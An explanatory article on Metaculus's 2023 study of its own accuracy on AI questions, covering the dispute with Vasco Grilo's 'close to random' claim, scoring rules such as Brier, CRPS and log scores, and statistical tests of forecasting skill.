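# "Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record": the 2023 analysis of how accurate Metaculus was about AI

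## What Metaculus published and which questions it counted

In May 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus published *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, a study of how accurate the site had been about artificial intelligence (AI). Peter Mühlbacher and Peter Scoblic, the site's research scientist and its director of nuclear risk, graded users' forecasts on all 152 of the site's AI questions that already had an answer. The site's combined forecasts beat simple rules such as answering 50% to everything, by a moderate margin on yes-or-no questions and a larger one on questions about numbers and dates. Mühlbacher and Scoblic were replying to a post from two months earlier, whose author had found that the site's AI forecasts were close to random.

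### How the site works

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Users submit probabilities and the site combines them. Unlike in a prediction market, nobody buys or sells anything. Staff write many of the questions. Any logged-in user can also propose one, and moderators choose which to publish.

A binary question resolves yes or no, and users answer it with a probability. One example in Metaculus' *FAQ* is whether US unemployment would stay above 5% through November 2021 (it did not). A continuous question, which the FAQ calls a "range question", has a number or a date as its answer, and users give a probability distribution over a range. Continuous questions that ask when something will happen are called date questions. Much of the public interest in AI forecasting is in date questions, such as "when will the first general AI system appear?"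 Users can revise a forecast until the question closes.

Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question. Metaculus does not score questions that they annul or resolve as ambiguous, so a track record covers only questions that received a definite answer. Administrators resolve a question as ambiguous when nobody can establish the facts, as with one about the average price of a ransomware kit in 2022, a figure that Microsoft's annual report no longer gave. They annul a question when the facts are clear but the wording is not, as with one that asked when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" without defining the word. Before April 2023, when annulment became a separate outcome, administrators called both kinds ambiguous.

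Metaculus's main combined forecast is the Community Prediction, a weighted median of users' forecasts. Metaculus keeps only each person's latest forecast, ranks these from oldest to newest, and gives newer ones more weight. In an FAQ example that ignores the weights, two people forecast 80% and 60%, so the Community Prediction is 70%. A third person forecasts 20%, and it falls to 60%, the middle value. When the person at 60% withdraws, it becomes 50%, halfway between the remaining two. One extreme forecast barely moves a median. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction for a while after a question opens, so that the first few forecasts do not pull later ones towards them.

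In 2023 the site had a second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction. It gave more weight to users who had been accurate in the past, and then extremised the result, moving the combined probability further from 50%. A combined 70% might become 78%. Extremising is meant to correct for the fact that averages of many people's forecasts tend to be too cautious.

Metaculus deprecated this second aggregate in November 2024, according to its FAQ, and users can now see it only in a tool called the Aggregation Explorer. For questions on all topics that resolved in 2021, the FAQ gives scores of 0.107 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.108 for the Community Prediction, a negligible difference. The gap was wider on AI questions, as the results below show. But people who open an AI question today see the Community Prediction, so its scores are what matter for present use.

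### The claim of March 2023

*Exploring Metaculus' community predictions* (Vasco Grilo, 24 March 2023) compared the Brier scores that Metaculus displays on its track record page. A Brier score measures accuracy as the squared difference between a probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The Community Prediction scored 0.126 across all topics and 0.237 in the category "Artificial intelligence", a score Grilo described as close to random.

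Grilo had already cautioned in the post that the Metaculus Prediction did much better than the Community Prediction in the same category, scoring 0.168, and that AI questions also appeared in other categories, such as "AI and Machine Learning". Grilo also recalculated the Community Prediction's score from data on individual questions, using a coarser set of dates, and got 0.230. This is some outside evidence that Metaculus's own figure was right for the questions it covered.

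A commenter then asked how accurate the forecasts were further ahead of the event. Grilo answered that the Community Prediction on AI questions scored 0.198 at the time of resolution and did worse earlier, scoring 0.240 six months before and 0.254 a year before. The year-ahead score is slightly worse than always saying 50%, but it comes from only 13 questions and the six-month score from 21, so both are weak evidence.

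### The reply, and the choice of categories

Metaculus does not name Grilo in the text of its reply, but it cites the figure of 0.237. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Javier Prieto, 2023), a later study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, also describes the analysis as a response to the March post. Metaculus argued that one could reach the "near chance" verdict only by limiting the sample to a small part of its AI questions or by treating a score of 0.207 as no better than a coin flip. The first point concerns which questions count as AI questions, and the second is a matter of statistics.

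The analysis counted a question if it belonged to at least one of these four categories on the site:

- "Computer Science: AI and Machine Learning"
- "Computing: Artificial Intelligence"
- "Computing: AI"
- "Series: Forecasting AI Progress"

The resulting sample had 64 binary questions, on which 2,052 users had made 10,497 forecasts, and 88 continuous questions, on which 1,114 users had made 13,683. Both kinds averaged around 160 forecasts per question, but the continuous questions had about half as many forecasters in total. Those forecasters made roughly twelve forecasts each, compared with about five each on the binary questions.

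*Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* (Grilo, 2023) mainly compares Metaculus with a simple statistical rule, but its table also lists the site's Brier scores for each AI category separately, which shows how much the choice of category matters. Grilo compiled the table in April, between the first post and the reply.

| Category | Resolved binary questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
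|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 46 | 0.234 | 0.175 |
| AI and Machine Learning | 45 | 0.210 | 0.166 |
| AI ambiguity series | 7 | 0.203 | 0.051 |
| AI Milestones | 7 | 0.219 | 0.091 |
| Any AI category | 64 | 0.210 | 0.160 |

The categories overlap, so the rows add up to more than 64. At least 27 questions must belong to both large categories. Grilo also looked for binary questions in the "Forecasting AI Progress" series and found none that had resolved, so Metaculus's sample probably includes only continuous questions from that series.

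Metaculus was right that the wider set gives a better score, but its phrase "only a small subset" is harder to defend. The category Grilo used in March held 46 of the full set's 64 resolved binary questions, or about seven in ten of those to which a Brier score can apply. The subset is small only relative to all 152 questions, which include 88 continuous questions that can't have a Brier score. The other 18 binary questions improved the average. If each question counts equally, they must have scored about 0.15, far better than the 46. Neither Grilo nor Metaculus explains why. The 18 questions may have been easier, or the difference may be luck, given how few there were.

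Metaculus adds that "a recent analysis agrees with" its figure of 0.207, but doesn't name the analysis in the text. Grilo's April post is the most likely candidate, because it has the same number of binary questions and appeared only weeks before. Its figure is 0.210, a difference too small to affect any conclusion. The two sources differ more on the Metaculus Prediction. Grilo lists 0.160 over the whole life of the questions, while Metaculus reports 0.182 and doesn't explain the difference in its reply. Grilo's table also gives 0.182 as the score of the same aggregate when a tenth of each question's lifetime had passed, though the match may be a coincidence.

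### The results

Metaculus scored the continuous questions with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), the counterpart of the Brier score for forecast distributions. Lower scores are again better. The baseline in the table is the score of a forecaster with no information, who gives every binary question a 50% probability and spreads probability evenly over the range of every continuous question.

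| Questions | Score used | Baseline | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 binary | Brier score | 0.25 | 0.207 | 0.182 |
| 88 continuous | CRPS | 0.172 | 0.096 | 0.103 |

The Community Prediction's error was 17% below the baseline on binary questions and 44% below it on continuous ones. The second aggregate was clearly more accurate than the Community Prediction on binary questions and slightly less accurate on continuous ones, so using past accuracy and extremising helped only with the binary ones. Prieto pointed out in July 2023 that even the corrected result was worse than the site's average over all topics. One part of Grilo's original observation, that Metaculus was less accurate about AI than about most things, still held after the reply. Metaculus suspected that AI questions are harder than many others, which is plausible, but its analysis did not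 measure difficulty.

### A mixed set of subjects

The 152 questions are about AI in a loose sense. Metaculus says its categories cover the capabilities of AI systems, funding for laboratories, AI laws, company strategy, the popularity of research fields, adoption by society, export bans, and the hardware that AI needs. A forecaster who knew a lot about chip exports and publication counts could do well on this set while being badly wrong about what AI systems would be able to do.

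"Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record" argues that a forecaster who misjudges something basic, such as access to hardware, will probably also misjudge the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. Getting the basics right is therefore necessary, except perhaps for very distant forecasts, but it may not be enough. The paper warns that a good record across the whole set of questions "doesn't guarantee that predictions on any specific AI question will be accurate". It also says there is no settled answer to which past questions one should use to judge a forecast, but defends its own broad set as the best option available.

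This caveat limits the result more than its place near the end of the text suggests. Most people who consult Metaculus about AI are interested in a few large questions, above all when AGI will arrive. The sample includes only questions that had resolved by spring 2023, so it cannot include that one. The analysis also doesn't break down its scores by subject, so readers can't tell whether Metaculus did better on capabilities than on funding or law.

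The analysis also lacks the "investigation of the factors that enhance or degrade accuracy" promised in its introduction. It only compares two aggregates, two kinds of question and a baseline. Grilo had looked for such factors in the March post, checking 17 properties of questions against the Brier score on 33 binary questions from the "Artificial intelligence" category. Forecasts tended to be less accurate on questions where the Community Prediction had moved around a lot without becoming more certain (a correlation of 0.36, with a p-value of 0.039). There was a weaker sign that questions with more forecasts had worse scores. But with 17 such tests, about one would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance alone, and exactly one did. After both pieces, it was still unknown what makes an AI forecast on Metaculus more or less accurate.

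### Authors, data and code

The Metaculus (2023) notebook is dated 30 May 2023 and was edited on 20 March 2024. A copy appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum on 1 May 2023. The Metaculus page lists only Mühlbacher and Scoblic as authors, while the forum version adds Will Aldred, an AI forecasting research analyst at Metaculus.

All three worked for Metaculus, whose accuracy they were grading. A commenter on the forum called this "an obvious conflict of interest", though without alleging any mistake, and asked whether the data and analysis were available so that others could repeat the work. Mühlbacher replied that the data was available through Metaculus's API, which lets outside programs fetch information from the site. The code was written in the programming language Julia as part of a larger project. Mühlbacher called it "a bit of a mess", but offered to send it to the commenter or to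 clean it up and make it more public.

The binary results were easier for outsiders to check than the continuous ones. Anyone could look up Brier scores by category on the site's track record page, as Grilo did, and Grilo's recalculation from individual questions came close to the published figure for one category. The page did not show the CRPS at the time, though another commenter suggested adding it, and Grilo's March post left out the accuracy of continuous questions. Outsiders would have had to fetch the data and write the scoring code themselves to confirm the 0.096 on continuous questions, which was the stronger of the two results.

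## How the forecasts were scored

Metaculus scored the forecast at each moment, using the Brier score for binary questions and the CRPS for continuous ones, and then averaged these scores over the time that the question was open. The site ranked its users by the log score, which the analysis did not use.

### The Brier score

The Brier score of a forecast p is

(p − o)²

where o is 1 if the question resolves yes and 0 if it resolves no. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the answer is yes and 0.8² = 0.64 if the answer is no.

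Always saying 50% scores 0.25 because the forecast is off by 0.5 whatever happens. Picking probabilities at random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, is worse. It scores 1/3 on average, because the average of p² over that range is 1/3. The difference comes from squaring the errors. A random guesser is sometimes off by 0.1 and sometimes by 0.9, and the 0.81 for the large miss far outweighs the 0.01 for the small one.

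Because the score is a squared error, its square root gives a typical size of error. In the April 2023 post, Grilo used the square root to interpret the Community Prediction's score of 0.210 on AI questions. A forecaster would get the same score by giving 54.2% on every question that resolved yes and 45.8% on every question that resolved no. Real errors vary between questions and over time, so these percentages illustrate the average error rather than any actual forecast.

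### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters cannot expect a better score by stating something they don't believe, and strictly proper if doing so always gives them a worse expected score. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the general theory.

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives an example of a scoring rule that is not proper. The question is whether a fair die will land on six, and the score is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so higher is better. An honest forecaster says 17% and averages 0.72, while one who says 5% averages 0.80, so exaggerating improves the average score. Exaggerating doesn't help under the Brier score, where lower is better. For the same die, the honest forecast averages 0.139, while 5% averages 0.153 and 30% averages 0.157.

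The same holds for any binary question. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Stating p = q removes the first term. The second term comes from the question's uncertainty and doesn't depend on p.

Until late 2023, Metaculus awarded users points based on the log score, which is also a proper scoring rule, so users who wanted points had a reason to state their real beliefs. Metaculus could therefore regrade the same forecasts with other proper rules without penalising anyone for forecasting with a different goal.

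### The CRPS

On a continuous question the forecast is a whole distribution. Metaculus first rescaled each question's range to run from 0 to 1, so that dollars, days and numbers of papers were on the same footing. The score is then

CRPS = ∫₀¹ (F(x) − 1{o ≤ x})² dx

Here o is the outcome and F(x) is the probability the forecaster gave to an answer of x or less. The term 1{o ≤ x} is 1 if the outcome was x or less and 0 otherwise.

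The CRPS can be thought of as scoring a long list of binary questions. A forecaster who gives a distribution for next year's number of AI papers implicitly gives a probability that it will be at most 1,000, at most 1,001, and so on. Each probability has a Brier score, and the CRPS is the average of those scores. Du (2020) notes in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* that if the forecaster puts all the probability on one value, the CRPS equals the distance between that value and the outcome. The Community Prediction's score of 0.096 is therefore as good as naming a single number each time and missing by slightly less than a tenth of the range.

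The baseline forecast spreads probability evenly, so F(x) = x. For every x below the outcome, the right answer to "at most x?" is no, and the squared error is x². For every x above it the right answer is yes, and the squared error is (1 − x)². Together these come to

(o³ + (1 − o)³)/3

A forecast that treats every value in the range as equally likely scores 1/12, or 0.083, when the outcome is in the middle of the range, and 1/3 when it is at either edge. If outcomes are spread evenly across the range, the average score is 1/6, or 0.167. Metaculus reported an average of 0.172 for such forecasts on its 88 questions, so the outcomes were, on average, about as far from the middle of their ranges as evenly spread outcomes would have been.

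Some ranges have closed bounds, which means the answer cannot fall outside them. If a bound is open, forecasters also give a probability that the answer will lie beyond it. All the older questions had closed bounds, while newer ones could have either kind at each end. The integral covers only the range itself, so the score does not depend on how far past an open bound the answer falls. On a date question, for example, forecasters get the same score whether the event happens a day or decades after the range ends.

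### Averaging over time

Metaculus weighted each forecast by how long it stood between the first forecast and the question's close. Suppose a forecast stands at 60% for one month and then at 90% for two months, and the question resolves yes. The first month scores 0.16 and each later month scores 0.01, so the question scores (0.16 + 2 × 0.01)/3 = 0.06.

Scoring only the last forecast would give 0.01. This overstates forecasters' foresight, because news has often settled the matter by the time a question resolves, and a forecast of 99% is then easy to make. Grilo's March post reported a Brier score of 0.126 for the Community Prediction across all topics, but a commenter found 0.092 after leaving the site's track record page on its default setting, which scored forecasts at resolution. Grilo had chosen "all times", which gives the score a reader should expect when looking at a question at a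 random moment while it is open. The AI analysis also used this stricter method.

If a time-averaged score stops when a question resolves early, a user can gain by forecasting too high at first and lower later. Metaculus gives the example "Will a new human land on the Moon before 2030?", which can resolve yes at any time but no only at the end. Metaculus's current scores remove this incentive by scoring the days between resolution and the scheduled close as zero, which in those scores is equal to chance. The appendix to the 2023 analysis mentions no such correction. This probably made little difference, since no user was competing on the scores in the analysis.

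### Were forecasters better on continuous questions?

Metaculus wrote that forecasters "performed better on continuous questions than binary ones", comparing a CRPS of 0.096 with a Brier score of 0.207. It called the two scores roughly comparable because the CRPS is an average of Brier scores. But a forecaster who knows nothing would score 0.172 on continuous questions and 0.25 on binary ones, a difference of 0.078, which is about 70% of the 0.111 gap between the raw scores. The continuous baseline is lower because many of the implicit "at most x?" questions are easy. For example, a uniform forecast gives only a 5% chance to an answer in the lowest twentieth of the range, which is usually about right.

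Comparing each score with its own baseline is fairer. Meteorologists do this with a skill score, which Gneiting and Raftery define as the forecaster's improvement over a reference forecast, divided by the improvement a perfect forecast would make. A perfect Brier score or CRPS is 0, so the skill score is 1 − (score / baseline).

| Forecast | Improvement on binary questions | Improvement on continuous questions |
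|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 17% | 44% |
| Metaculus Prediction | 27% | 40% |

The claim holds up for both aggregates, although the gap is about half as large for the Metaculus Prediction.

Another difficulty is that whoever writes a continuous question chooses its range. Suppose that anyone with a little knowledge expects an answer between 400 and 600, and the answer turns out to be 500. If the range runs from 0 to 1,000, the uniform forecast scores 0.083. A forecaster who spreads probability evenly between 400 and 600 scores 0.017, an improvement of 80%. If the writer had instead set the range at 400 to 600, this forecast would be the uniform forecast, and the improvement would be zero, even though the forecaster knows just as much. Binary questions have a similar problem, since the writer can ask about something that is almost certain.

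The uniform forecast's baseline score of 0.172 shows that question writers did not usually set very wide ranges centred on the obvious answer, which would have produced a score close to 0.083. But a range that stretches much too far in one direction puts the answer near an edge and raises the baseline, so a mixture of the two kinds could average 0.172. When Metaculus explained its new scoring system later in 2023, it described a uniform forecast as "pretty easy to beat".

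Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores on different sets of questions reflect both a forecaster's skill and how predictable the questions are. Metaculus users probably did better on the continuous questions, but the difference between 44% and 17% does not reliably measure how much better.

### The log score

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. As Metaculus reports it, higher is better. With logarithms to base 2, and with the score of a 50% forecast subtracted, the log score of a binary forecast is

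log₂(p / 0.5)

where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. The result is in bits of information relative to a uniform forecast. A score of 0 means that the forecast was no more informative than 50%, and 1 bit is the most that a binary question allows.

| Probability given to what happened | Log score in bits | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.68 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
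| 20% | −1.32 | 0.64 |
| 1% | −5.64 | 0.980 |
| 0.1% | −8.97 | 0.998 |

The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score. Lowering a forecast from 1% to 0.1% on something that then happens worsens the log score by 3.3 bits but the Brier score by only 0.018. A forecast of 0% on something that happens has a log score of minus infinity. Metaculus preferred log scores for ranking users because they are more sensitive to probabilities below 10% or above 90%, where many of the most consequential events lie.

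On a continuous question, the log score depends on the height of the forecast distribution at the outcome. On the rescaled range, a uniform forecast has a height of 1 and scores 0 bits. A forecast spread evenly over one fifth of the range has a height of 5 in that fifth, so it scores 2.3 bits if the answer falls there and minus infinity if it doesn't. Metaculus now adds a thin uniform layer of height 0.01 to every distribution, which limits the loss to about 6.6 bits.

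The log score depends only on the probability density that a forecast gave to the actual answer. Statisticians call such a rule local, and Du argues for it because the CRPS can give odd results. Suppose a forecaster is sure that the answer will lie in either the lowest or the highest fifth of the range, with equal chances. If the answer lands exactly in the middle, which the forecaster thought impossible, the CRPS is 0.183. If it lands at the centre of the lowest fifth, which the forecaster thought quite likely, the CRPS is worse, at 0.208. Unlike the log score, though, the CRPS gives credit for being close. Metaculus surveyed its users about the two approaches in 2023, got a fairly even split, and kept the log score.

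### The exchange between Grilo and Mühlbacher

In a comment on the forum version of the analysis, Grilo pointed out that the choice of scoring rule affected the comparison between the two aggregates. They were nearly equal on the CRPS, but their log scores on the track record page were 0.969 and 0.842. Grilo at first thought a higher log score was worse and concluded that the Community Prediction had done worse, but corrected the comment after Mühlbacher replied that higher is better. Grilo did not say which score belonged to which aggregate, but the order of the ratio and Mühlbacher's reply both imply that the Community Prediction scored 0.969.

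Mühlbacher's explanation was overconfidence. The CRPS, as computed in the analysis, cannot be worse than 1, so making a badly wrong forecast more confident changes its score little. The log score has no such limit in principle. On the worst continuous AI questions, the Community Prediction had been overconfident, and extremising made the Metaculus Prediction even more overconfident.

The questions with the worst log scores will tend to look overconfident, because forecasts score badly when they give the actual outcome a low probability. Mühlbacher also pointed to the calibration display on the track record page, which is better evidence because it covers all the questions. The explanation also agrees with *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules* (2019), which shows that outliers affect the log score more than the CRPS when forecasts have a bell-curve shape. Du finds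 that a bell curve that is too wide gets a better log score than one that is too narrow by the same factor, but a worse CRPS. Du cautions that this does not hold for every kind of distribution.

Mühlbacher, when asked, did not choose between the rules, but thought that local rules have more appealing theoretical properties and probably add noise in practice. Grilo leaned towards the CRPS because it uses the whole distribution. The choice matters little for the main result, since both aggregates beat a uniform forecast on either rule. It matters more for the Metaculus Prediction, which looks only slightly worse than the Community Prediction on the CRPS but clearly worse on the log score.

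### The scores Metaculus uses now

In November 2023, Metaculus replaced its points with two scores, both based on the log score. The Baseline score compares a forecast with chance. For binary questions it is the log score in bits multiplied by 100, so a forecast of 80% scores +68 if the answer is yes and −132 if it is no.

Metaculus scaled the Baseline score for continuous questions so that the average would roughly match the average for binary questions. As of November 2023, both averages were +13. Because of this scaling, comparing the averages cannot show whether forecasters are better at continuous questions than binary ones.

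The Peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question. It is 100 times the average difference between a user's log score and each other user's, using natural logarithms. If three people forecast 90%, 80% and 50% on a question that resolves yes, their Peer scores are about +35, +18 and −53, which add up to zero. Comparing users with each other largely removes the effect of easy questions. Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* gives the example of "Will the sun rise tomorrow", where everyone answers 99.9% and gains about 100 Baseline points but no Peer points. Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores.

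Metaculus compares two forecasters using a head-to-head score, which its *Comparing Forecasting Track Records for AI Benchmarking and Beyond* describes as a Peer score with only two participants. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, used this score to compare professional forecasters with AI forecasting bots and found the professionals ahead by a statistically insignificant 0.26 points per question. Head-to-head and Peer scores measure forecasters' accuracy relative to each other on the same questions, but the 2023 dispute was about absolute accuracy.

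## Whether the scores show skill

The Community Prediction scored 0.207 on 64 binary questions, where lower is better and always saying 50% would have scored 0.25. Metaculus argued that this lead was too large to be luck, but it tested whether the forecasts were calibrated, and a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing nothing about the individual questions. A more direct calculation suggests that the forecasts did contain information about the outcomes, but leaves some doubt about whether they were better than a constant 50%.

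### Metaculus's argument

Metaculus first considered a hypothetical, perfectly calibrated forecaster. When this forecaster gives an event probability p, it happens with probability p, so the expected Brier score is p(1 − p). This is 0.25 at 50%, 0.21 at 70% and 0.09 at 90%, and it is worse than 0.207 for forecasts between about 29% and 71%. Even this forecaster would score close to 0.25 if most of the questions were toss-ups, and could beat 0.207 only if a reasonable number of questions had probabilities outside that range.

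In a comment on the Metaculus analysis, Grilo objected to its phrase "true probability". Someone with enough information could predict even a coin flip almost with certainty, so Grilo preferred "resilient probability", meaning one that new information is unlikely to change. Mühlbacher agreed that the phrase was "somewhat silly" but kept it, because the alternative requires saying which information a forecaster could reasonably obtain. The objection matters because the formula p(1 − p) sets a limit only for forecasters who have the same information, and a better-informed forecaster can score lower on the same questions. The Metaculus Prediction, which the site computed from the same users' forecasts, scored 0.182.

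To check the calibration of the real forecasts, Metaculus next charted the Community Prediction against the fraction of questions that resolved yes, with 50% confidence intervals. If forecasts are calibrated, about half of these intervals should cross the diagonal line where forecast and frequency are equal, and about half did. This is a weak test with so few questions. If they were split into ten equal groups, for example, each group would have about six questions, and a frequency near 70% would have a standard error of almost 19 percentage points.

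Finally, Metaculus ran a simulation that took each question's average Community Prediction as its true probability. It drew 64 random outcomes, computed the Brier score, and repeated this many times. Nearly a quarter of the simulated scores were worse than 0.207, the real Community Prediction's score, so a perfectly calibrated Community Prediction could easily have received the same score. Metaculus concluded that nobody can say the Community Prediction is near chance if the data cannot rule out perfect calibration.

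It also wrote that always saying 50% would be 19% worse than 0.207, and random guessing 57% worse. Those percentages follow from rounding 0.207 to 0.21 and 1/3 to 0.33. The exact figures are about 21% and 61%, so the rounding slightly weakened Metaculus's own case. (The 21% is the same lead as the 17% given earlier, measured against 0.207 instead of 0.25.)

### Calibration without skill

Good calibration alone doesn't show skill, because someone who answers every question with the base rate is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which questions will resolve yes.

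One can see this by splitting the Brier score into three parts. Group the questions by the forecast they received. Then

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

The calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's forecast and the share of its questions that resolved yes. Discrimination is the average squared gap between that share and the base rate. Uncertainty is the base rate times (one minus the base rate), and forecasters can't affect it.

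Suppose 8 of 20 questions resolve yes, so the base rate is 40% and the uncertainty is 0.24. Anna forecasts 40% on every question. Ben and Carla both rate the same ten questions as likely and the other ten as unlikely. Seven of the likely questions resolve yes, and one of the unlikely ones does.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 40% on all | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
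| Ben | 70% or 10% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Carla | 90% or 0% | 0.025 | 0.09 | 0.175 |

Anna and Ben are both perfectly calibrated, but only Ben knows anything about individual questions. Carla is overconfident but still much more useful than Anna, even though Anna would pass a calibration test and Carla, given enough questions, would fail it.

A Metaculus employee described the same problem in an essay for the Metaculus Journal. The employee proposed comparing a forecaster's actual score with the average of p(1 − p) over their forecasts, which is the score they should expect if they believe their own forecasts. But the employee pointed out that a forecaster can cheat by always saying 50%, which makes both scores exactly 0.25. If both scores are high, the forecaster may be excellent and the questions hard, or the forecaster may be poor but not overconfident. The Community Prediction's actual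 and expected scores on AI questions were both fairly high, so this comparison can't show whether it had skill.

Metaculus's argument would work if it had shown that the Community Prediction was calibrated, because calibrated forecasts that differ from question to question, as these did, must have some discrimination. But it showed only that 64 questions were too few to reject calibration, and many badly calibrated forecasters would also pass a test with so few questions.

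### How likely is the score by chance?

Metaculus didn't publish a test of its binary forecasts against a forecaster without skill, but its simulation gives enough information for a rough one. The calculation below assumes that the 64 questions were independent and that every forecast was the same distance d from 50%.

If every forecast is a distance d from 50%, one on the right side of 50% scores (0.5 − d)² and one on the wrong side scores (0.5 + d)². If the forecasts are calibrated, their scores average 0.25 − d², with a standard error of d√(1 − 4d²)/8. For about a quarter of simulated scores to be worse than 0.207, d² must be about 0.061 and d about 0.25, so a typical forecast was near 25% or 75%.

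If the outcomes had been coin flips, forecasts this far from 50% would have had an average Brier score of about 0.311 (0.25 plus their mean squared distance from 50%), with a standard error of 0.031. The actual score of 0.207 is more than three standard errors better, a result that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

Coin flips are a lenient comparison, though, because forecasters can beat them just by knowing that most questions resolve no. Suppose instead that 36.5% of the questions resolved yes, the rate Grilo found in the "Artificial intelligence" category, and that the forecasts had the same average but were shuffled among the questions. They would score about 0.275, with a standard error of 0.025. The actual score is still 2.7 standard errors better, so the forecasters probably knew something about the individual questions.

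The comparison with always saying 50% is much closer. To score 0.207, the Community Prediction must have been on the right side of 50% about 71% of the time. This gives a standard error of 0.028, so its lead of 0.043 over the 0.25 from always saying 50% is only about 1.5 standard errors. If its long-run score on such questions were 0.25, it would get a lead this large about 6% of the time. The Metaculus Prediction's lead of 0.068 is between 2 and 2.6 standard errors, depending on how far extremising moved its forecasts.

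The results differ because confident forecasts are penalized more when they are wrong. A forecaster who says 75% must be right more than 62.5% of the time to beat someone who always says 50%. The Community Prediction was probably right more often than that, but 64 questions are not quite enough to be sure.

"Close to random" is therefore wrong if it means the forecasts were unrelated to the outcomes, but it is more defensible as a description of how much a user gained on average. In April 2023, Grilo argued that replacing 50% with 45.8% or 54.2%, the typical forecasts that match a score of 0.210, would not usually change a decision. But Grilo added that this matters less than it seems, because the gain on some individual questions is larger.

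All of these calculations are too favourable if the questions were correlated, as AI questions often are. One unexpectedly capable language model can settle several benchmark questions at once. The 2023 simulation treated every question as independent. If the 64 questions were equivalent to only 32 independent ones, the lead over coin flips would fall from 3.4 standard errors to 2.4, and the lead over always saying 50% from 1.5 to 1.1. Metaculus now gives some questions less weight in its tournaments for AI forecasting bots to counteract correlated resolutions, according to its 2026 *FutureEval Spring Results*.

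### Harder baselines

Always saying 50% is easy to beat when most questions resolve no. About 70% of the questions in the site's main feed resolve no, according to Metaculus, and someone who answered 30% to every question in that feed would score 0.21. Grilo tried two baselines that use this kind of information.

The March post's baseline was the base rate known in hindsight. Of the binary questions Grilo analysed in the "Artificial intelligence" category, 36.5% had resolved yes, and forecasting 36.5% on every question would have scored 0.232. The Community Prediction did about as well, scoring 0.237 in this category by Metaculus's count and 0.230 by Grilo's. The Metaculus Prediction scored 0.168, clearly better than both.

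This comparison is demanding because nobody knew the base rate in advance, and it covers only one category. Neither Grilo nor Metaculus gives the base rate for all 64 questions. If it was also 36.5%, the Community Prediction's score of 0.207 was 0.025 better than the score from always forecasting the base rate, a difference of less than one standard error.

The April post used only information that was available when each question opened. Grilo applied Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates a probability as

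(1 + number of past questions that resolved yes) / (2 + number of past questions resolved)

The rule gives 50% when there are no past questions and 40% when one of three past questions resolved yes. Grilo counted only past questions that shared at least one category with the new one. On AI questions the rule scored 0.248, which is no better in practice than always saying 50%, while the Community Prediction scored 0.210. The rule's score covers 56 questions and the Community Prediction's covers 64, because Grilo left out questions that Metaculus had posted in groups when scoring the rule.

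Grilo also tried a version that starts from Laplace's rule and moves steadily towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, as the closing date approaches. It scored 0.285, because its forecasts became more extreme without using any new information.

The simple rules beat the Community Prediction in two categories of seven questions each. In the "AI ambiguity series", Laplace's rule scored 0.144 against the Community Prediction's 0.203, and the version that drifts towards certainty scored 0.048. In "AI Milestones", Laplace's rule scored 0.200 against 0.219. Seven questions are too few to show much, especially when they belong to one series and may have resolved the same way for the same reason.

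### Forecasts made further ahead

In Grilo's April table, the Community Prediction scored 0.226 on AI questions a tenth of the way through their lifetimes, only 10% better than always predicting 50%.

The figures that Grilo gave a commenter in March go further back. They cover the "Artificial intelligence" category, apart from the last column.

| Time before resolution | AI questions | Community Prediction | Metaculus Prediction | Community Prediction, all topics |
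|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 46 | 0.198 | 0.128 | 0.092 |
| 1 month | 40 | 0.205 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| 6 months | 21 | 0.240 | 0.119 | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 13 | 0.254 | 0.107 | 0.145 |
| 3 years | 1 | 0.292 | 0.007 | 0.133 |

The table covers too few questions to show that the Community Prediction has no skill on AI a year ahead. With 13 questions, the standard error is around 0.06, so the true score at that distance could be anywhere from good to terrible.

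Comparing rows is also risky because each row covers different questions. Only long-running questions can have a score a year before resolution, and Grilo found that these resolve yes slightly less often, which makes them easier. This may help explain why the Metaculus Prediction seems to do better a year before resolution (0.107) than at resolution (0.128).

Each row compares the two aggregates on the same questions, and the Metaculus Prediction is more accurate in every row. At six months and at a year, its error is less than half the Community Prediction's. So useful information about AI was available that far ahead, at least for these questions, and the Community Prediction didn't reflect much of it.

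However, the size of this advantage is uncertain. Over all AI categories, the Metaculus Prediction did 36% better than always saying 50% by Grilo's score of 0.160, and 27% better by Metaculus's score of 0.182. Grilo's table also shows 0.182 for forecasts scored a tenth of the way through, but Metaculus can't have got both its figures that way, because the Community Prediction's score at that point was 0.226, not the 0.207 Metaculus gives.

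There was almost no evidence about forecasts made several years ahead. Only one resolved question in the AI category had a forecast from three years earlier. Grilo told another commenter that the whole site had only eight questions with a score from five years before.

### The continuous questions

The evidence of skill is stronger for continuous questions. Metaculus used a bootstrap to estimate how much the average score could vary by luck. It repeatedly drew random sets of resolved questions, allowing repeats, and averaged each set's scores. The probability of an average as bad as the uniform forecast's 0.172 was below 0.1%.

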